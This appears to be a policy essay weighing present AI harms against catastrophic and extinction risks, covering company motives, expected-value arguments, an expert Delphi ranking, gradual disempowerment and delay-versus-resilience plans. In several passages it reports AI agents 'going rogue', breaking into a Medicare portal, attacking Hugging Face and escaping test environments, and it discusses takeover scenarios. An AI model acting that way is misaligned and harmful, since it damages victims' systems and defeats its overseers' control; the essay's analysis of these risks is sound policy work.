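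Researchers could get closer to an answer by examining how committees use their time. If a committee adds five hearings on extinction and holds five fewer on privacy, that would support the critics' claim, but if it holds as many on privacy as before, it has probably not been distracted. Some measures avoid this competition for time. The Australian plan to make companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour would address present harms and reveal warning signs of worse ones through the same law.

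### Company conduct

The suspicion that companies spread fear to sell their products has some logic. As Ball says, a technology that could wipe out civilisation must be very powerful, and an investor might want a share in it. Some companies also warn about AI while resisting rules. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports that a couple of weeks before Coxon resigned, Altman and Musk took part in an international meeting at which the American government urged other countries to regulate AI lightly. It also reports that Anthropic had refused to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model to test before release.

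But the warnings of September 2026 would have been bad marketing. Lennard herself notes that AI shares fell. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses when the AI companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations and prepare to sell shares to the public. Coxon and Hubinger were also employees speaking for themselves, and Coxon said that executives express more fear in private than in the press, which is the reverse of what a marketing campaign would need. Big Technology adds that a whistleblower can build a career on such warnings, though this doesn't make the warnings false.

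The version about regulation is harder to dismiss. A company might welcome rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't, and a slowdown that binds everyone would protect the companies that are ahead. That would explain why executives call for restraint and still want to shape the rules. They could still be sincere, since they can believe in a danger and also prefer the remedy that suits their business.

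*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) proposes a test of whether the executives who signed the extinction statement were sincere. It argues that if they believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. None of them did. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI decided to stop training for 11 days and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Those decisions fall far short of what the paper called for, but unlike signing a statement, they required the company to give something up.

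Whatever the companies' motives, the strategy succeeds only if they escape some responsibility for present harms. Ball thinks the language of rogue machines helps them do this. Reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" drew attention to the agents and away from the people who had switched off the usual safeguards and left open a route to the internet. The linguist Brigitte Nerlich made a similar complaint about the independent report on the attack, which describes agents as coordinators and recruiters but never describes the companies as in charge.

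This is a more plausible mechanism than a shortage of attention, because the attack was on every front page and readers could still have blamed the wrong party. But so far officials and courts have not excused companies. The head of the US Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors, OpenAI had to answer to an Australian parliamentary hearing within two weeks of the Medicare disclosure, and the copyright suits against it continued throughout the news coverage of extinction. Authors and publishers sue because they have lost money, and a judge has to decide their case regardless of what is in the news.

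### Whether the charge of distraction delays action

If the danger of extinction is real, dismissing it as a distraction may delay measures against it. The philosopher Huw Price made this objection to Nature's editors in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He starts from the rule in risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He argues that anyone who wants to set aside the risk of extinction therefore needs to be extremely sure that it is negligible. Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to be that sure, he says, yet they called the warnings "fearmongering" and questioned the motives of the scientists behind them. He found this close to reckless in a journal with so much influence.

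Price is right that Nature's editors did not refute the forecast, but his rule doesn't show that their complaint is wrong. Talk of a serious danger can still take time from other problems, just as preparing for a flood can delay repairs to a hospital. Price would need to show that officials did less about extinction because critics called it a distraction, and he offers no more evidence of this than the editors offered for their claim.

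Two cases suggest that the distraction argument could delay action on catastrophic risks. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of the British House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The committee also admitted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and that there were no early-warning indicators, which seems to be a reason to develop them. In California, Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 delayed the state's first law on catastrophic risk by a year. His complaint that the bill ignored smaller models resembled the distraction argument, but he was also worried about the cost to companies, so nobody can say how much that argument influenced his decision.

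The charge of distraction does the most damage when it leads people to ignore an event that is relevant to both extinction and present harms. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Readers who consider takeover a fantasy may dismiss the attack and so overlook the harm it did to Hugging Face. In 2023, Brauner and Chan's *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* argued that work on AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced after its agents' break-ins is a good example, because it protects other potential victims now and would be needed even more if the agents were harder to stop.

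## Which risks should come first

The priority argument is about how to divide limited money, so it can succeed even if the distraction argument fails. If talk of extinction had never drawn attention away from a present harm, a government with $100 million to spend on the dangers of AI still couldn't spend the same money on both research into controlling future systems and privacy investigations.

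Few people want to finish with one class of risk before starting on the other, so the practical question is where more money or staff would do the most good. That depends on how much has already gone to each risk. If a regulator has 200 people working on deepfakes and nobody checking whether AI agents can escape from test environments, hiring one person to check may achieve more than hiring a 201st deepfake investigator, even if deepfakes are the bigger problem.

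### The case for present harms

People who would put present harms first can point to known victims and tested remedies without relying on forecasts. Detroit police, for example, wrongfully arrested Robert Williams after a false facial recognition match. After the city restricted police use of the technology, anyone could count later wrongful arrests to see whether the restriction worked, but researchers studying superintelligence get no such feedback.

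Victims of present harms may also have claims that don't depend on how many people a policy helps. Anthropic owed money to the writers whose books it had pirated, and it could not have kept that money on the grounds that safety research might save more people than the payments would help. But this reasoning applies mainly to those who caused the harm. A government dividing a public budget also has duties to people who might die in a future disaster, even though nobody can name them yet.

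Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that policymakers and researchers should spend most of their effort on the more urgent present harms, because resources are limited and dangerous AI is still far off. It also recommends continuing research on misalignment in current models, since that might provide clues about the more distant danger.

The timing argument was stronger in July 2025, when Brookings published it. Brookings cited a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence. That remains relevant, although companies can change their approach. Brookings also argued that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even as well as an ordinary technician. By 2026 there was some evidence from Anthropic's own comparison,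 in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time.

How long a government can wait also depends on how long the work takes. If people need ten years to learn how to control a superintelligent system, they can start in 2035 if the system arrives in 2045, but should have started already if it arrives in 2035. Uncertainty about the date is therefore a reason to begin slow research early, but not to rush rules that a parliament could pass in a few months.

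### The case for catastrophic risk

A government that ignores deepfakes for five years can still ban them, though it can't undo the harm to earlier victims. Nobody can correct a mistake that leads to extinction, which is why Huw Price thinks even a small chance of it demands serious assessment. His argument is a good reason to investigate the danger, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on reducing it.

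Advocates often use expected value to work that out. They multiply the number of lives at stake by the change in probability that a project would bring about. Among 8 billion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth:

8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 expected lives

A $100 million project would cost $12,500 per expected life saved, far less than rich countries commonly spend to prevent a death. Counting future generations would make the project look even more cost-effective.

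The multiplication is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumed reduction:

| Assumed change in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per expected life |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by one in 100,000 | 80,000 | $1,250 |
| Falls by one in a million | 8,000 | $12,500 |
| Falls by one in a billion | 8 | $12.5 million |
| Rises by one in a million | −8,000 | None saved |

Nobody can test which row is right. Detecting a fall from 10% to 9.9999% by the usual statistical standards would require observing more than a trillion worlds with the project and as many without it.

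The last row matters because safety research can backfire, for example by making AI more useful and so speeding up its development. If a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected number of lives saved falls from 8,000 to 160.

#### Tiny probabilities and large ones

A common objection is that this reasoning would justify almost anything. Imagine a stranger who asks for $1,000 to stop a demon from killing everyone on Earth. If you give his story a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, paying him saves eight lives in expectation, at $125 each, which beats almost any charity. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the calculation, though philosophers disagree about what.

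Defenders of work on AI risk reply that the probabilities they use are not tiny. The median AI researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Such estimates are unreliable, but people insure their houses against fires that are much less likely.

This reply is right about the danger but doesn't cover the effect of a particular project, which may still be tiny. One way to close the gap is to treat the project as a share of a larger effort. Suppose that $100 billion spent worldwide would halve a 5% risk, a reduction of 2.5 percentage points. If every dollar contributed equally, a $100 million project would provide a thousandth of that:

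2.5% ÷ 1,000 = 0.0025%, or 25 in a million

A small probability of this kind is much less suspicious than the stranger's because it comes from contributing to a larger effort, as a single vote contributes to the result of an election. But the calculation assumes that the larger effort would work, so the expected-value argument is most convincing when a project's supporters can explain how it would lower the risk, and not merely that it concerns extinction. They can do this for a project that tests whether monitoring software catches an agent leaving its permitted environment.

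### How 272 experts ranked the risks

The most systematic attempt to rank present and future risks together is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. They asked experts to rate only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one.

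For each risk, every expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Fewer than 100 casualties or up to $100 million in losses counted as "substantial" harm. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. "Catastrophic" harm included outcomes far short of extinction, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

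The experts did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations carry on as before. In the other, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if nothing changes:

| Risk | Average severity, from 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
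| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new safeguards. With new safeguards, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Misalignment fell to 9%. The experts thought that unemployment and environmental damage could also become catastrophic, so the ranking doesn't divide neatly into present and future risks.

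The experts also disagreed about which risks should come first. When the researchers asked each of them to name three top concerns, only 26.8% gave the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks.

These percentages can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap. A race between companies, for instance, could produce the system that someone then uses for a cyberattack. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years, but the researchers never asked for a combined probability.

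The harm scale also puts a million deaths on the same level as $100 billion in losses. That works out at $100,000 per death, whereas American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million. An expert could therefore give cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe while expecting large financial losses and few deaths. This may partly explain why forecasting tournaments, which asked about 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Who took part probably matters too, because experts who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than their colleagues.

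For someone dividing a budget, the study's most important omission is that it didn't ask how effective or expensive any particular measure would be. In the safeguards scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competition fell by about ten percentage points, while the chance from concentrated power fell by only seven. That could mean that competition is easier to deal with, but the experts may have imagined quite different safeguards, and the researchers caution that higher estimates have more room to fall. The study is good evidence of what worries specialists, but not of which measures a government should fund.

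### Present harms as a route to catastrophe

Some researchers think present harms versus existential risk is a false choice because the first can lead to the second. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control, that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

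Her main example is set in 2040, though she doesn't offer the year as a forecast, and it doesn't depend on a superintelligent machine. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Unstable markets collapse, and people who no longer trust the news or their governments riot. Each country is too busy with its own crisis to help the others, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

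Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how a crisis can spread, but not that it would be permanent, and most economies recovered within a few years. Establishing an existential risk also requires explaining why the survivors could never rebuild.

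She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. She replies that the complexity is realistic, and that researchers should develop simulations and look for warning signs. That is a sensible research plan, but nobody yet knows how close any society is to such a threshold.

Even if Kasirzadeh is right, governments still have to set priorities, because her two proposals would compete for money and staff. She wants a network of bodies to monitor how harms build up in different sectors, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system, and centralised control of the most advanced AI development.

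Present harms would also rank differently under her theory than from a victim's point of view. A wrongful arrest can ruin someone's life without making the power grid more fragile. The police wronged Robert Williams, which is a better reason to help him than any effect his arrest had on the risk of collapse. Governments that cared about present harms only as steps towards collapse would have little reason to help him.

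### From lost jobs to lost influence

In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues described another slow route to catastrophe, gradual disempowerment. In their account, people lose influence over society without any AI system rebelling or any sudden collapse. It happens roughly like this:

1. AI systems do most work better or more cheaply than people, so employers stop needing human labour.
2. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike.
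3. Governments earn their revenue by taxing AI instead of workers, so they have less reason to keep citizens healthy, educated or content.
4. Officials rely on AI to draft and carry out laws, while AI also produces most of what people read and watch.
5. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. People may still vote, but their votes no longer have much effect.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts the process as an existential catastrophe only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. They might still be numerous and rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a harsher version, in which people who have lost their jobs can't afford basic necessities.

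The link between taxes and political influence matters to the argument. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future AI economy with states that live off oil, such as Saudi Arabia and Venezuela, and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia, where the government provides many citizens with jobs and benefits but gives them little political power. This makes Saudi Arabia the better comparison for gradual disempowerment, because it shows that people can be comfortable and still have little influence. Norway is a counterexample, since it was already a strong democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

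#### Objections

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes responding to the theory, points out that people can have income besides wages. If machines did all the work, the profits would go to the machines' owners, who would be human unless the law let AI systems own property. Governments could also tax any income AI systems earned. According to the notes, it is more likely that a few owners and officials would hold most of the power. The notes put the disempowerment of *all* humans at about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment, assuming developers can make AI do what people want.

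This is a strong objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But it is much less reassuring to people who own no shares, because it hardly matters to them whether machines or a few hundred strangers make the decisions.

The notes also suggest that preparing for a sudden takeover is more urgent because it would leave no time to react, while people could deal with a slower problem as it appears. That is reasonable for the early steps, but people need political influence to respond, and they would have less of it as the problem progressed. *Token Taxes* therefore proposes introducing a tax on the use of AI before governments lose the incentive to pass one.

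*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, replies that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Whether that is enough depends on why officials obey election results. If they obey mainly because angry workers could bring the country to a halt, votes would lose much of their force once nobody needed the workers. Votes would keep their force if officials obey because the law and their own values require it.

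Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, treats people as onlookers. Their scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows the damage. New technology has often provoked resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects different results in Europe, China and the United States, because their institutions differ so much.

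He is right that the scenarios are too smooth. But resistance doesn't always succeed, and he admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Today's office workers may be better at organising, but they would need to organise while employers still depend on their work, because a strike would have no effect after that.

The labour market evidence so far shows slower hiring in some jobs and lost freelance work, which is only the beginning of the first step. It doesn't show that people are losing political influence. Still, gradual disempowerment gives a better reason than Kasirzadeh's collapse scenario to treat some present harms as early signs of larger ones, because each step follows from an incentive that employers and governments already have.

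### Policies that serve one aim or both

A government can avoid part of the conflict by choosing measures that help with both kinds of risk.

| Policy | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Help if auditors test for bias or privacy violations | Help if auditors test for dangerous abilities and weak containment |
| Compulsory incident reports | Let victims learn what happened | Reveal warning signs |
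| Liability | Compensates victims and encourages care | Encourages care, but a company can't pay for the largest disasters |
| Removal of sexual images on request | Helps directly | No effect |
| Payments to authors | Help directly | Almost no effect |
| Research on controlling superintelligence | Little immediate effect | Helps if it succeeds |
| Searching private chats for weapons plans | Intrudes on privacy | May prevent an attack |
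| Limiting powerful models to a few approved companies | May concentrate power | May prevent misuse |

Audits help with both present harms and loss of control only if auditors test for both. A test of whether a recruitment model treats women fairly won't show whether an agent can break out of its test environment. The two kinds of test need different skills, so auditors can still neglect one risk if the law requiring audits doesn't specify what they must examine.

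Incident reports are more likely to help with both present harms and future loss of control. If OpenAI had promptly reported its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, Australia could have secured its systems sooner and other developers could have checked their own agents. The report would have been just as useful to people who don't believe superintelligence is possible.

Liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes, which gives it a reason to be careful. The Delphi panel judged users and the public to be the most exposed to AI risks, but thought governments and the developers of general-purpose models had the most responsibility for reducing them. Liability helps correct this imbalance, but it is weaker when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. A company worth $50 billion that does $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, and after an extinction nobody would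 be left to sue. Compulsory insurance would help with large disasters, since insurers could charge careless companies more, but it wouldn't help with extinction.

More funding wouldn't resolve the conflicts in the last two rows of the table. A developer that searches conversations for signs of someone planning a biological attack has to read many innocent ones. Licensing that keeps powerful models away from terrorists also protects companies that already have a licence from competition, and the Delphi panel rated concentrated power among the gravest risks. Legislators have to decide how much privacy or competition to give up, and how likely the attack is.

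### Delay or resilience

People who take AI's dangers seriously can still disagree widely about what to do, as two larger plans show. The AI Futures Project recommends delay, and in its scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", the American and Chinese governments act to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong and recovering quickly.

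Plan A allows rapid economic change. According to a footnote that a reader quotes below the announcement, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, even with severe limits on AI progress and robot production, and a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the wealth. That is growth of about 70% a year, and much of today's work would presumably disappear.

The plan's advantage is that ten extra years would give researchers time to work on control and let courts and parliaments catch up. The dividend would also address lost income, but not lost influence. People who depend on a state payment are in much the position that worries Kulveit and colleagues, unless they also have a secure way to stop the state from cutting it.

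Delaying future models would do little for people whom existing systems harm, since it wouldn't remove a sexual image made with AI or pay a translator who has lost work to it. If superintelligence would not have arrived before 2040 anyway, the two governments would also have restricted useful AI and robots for years without gaining the time they wanted. They would need to trust each other, or at least be able to check each other's compliance. One reader who commented on the announcement doubts that politicians will accept the idea of a race to superintelligence, and asks why a government that did accept it would leave the technology in private hands.

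Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures of this kind would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Its main dangers, such as inequality, would then resemble those of earlier technologies, and strict control could worsen them by leaving AI in fewer hands. They would rather reduce uncertainty about the risks and strengthen society against many kinds of failure.

Kasirzadeh's blackout scenario is a good test of resilience. If hospitals had their own power, grid operators could isolate a failing region, and people had a trusted source of news, the same cyberattack might cause a week of disruption instead of a collapse. These measures would also help after a storm or an attack by a human hacker, so the money would be well spent even if no AI catastrophe came.

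Resilience fails when recovery is impossible, as with extinction. Backup generators are no defence against a superintelligent system that anticipates them. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this gap because they reject the idea of superintelligence. Someone who sees even a 5% chance that superintelligence will arrive and escape control has a reason to want more than resilience.

Governments could prepare for Plan A without adopting it at once. Any treaty to limit AI would need inspectors who can tell how many advanced chips a country has and what it uses them for. Governments could develop those inspection methods now, at far less cost than an actual delay, and wait for stronger evidence before using them. They should agree in advance on what that evidence would be, because once a dangerous system is close, the leading companies and countries will have the most to lose from stopping and a strong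 incentive to argue that the evidence is still too weak.
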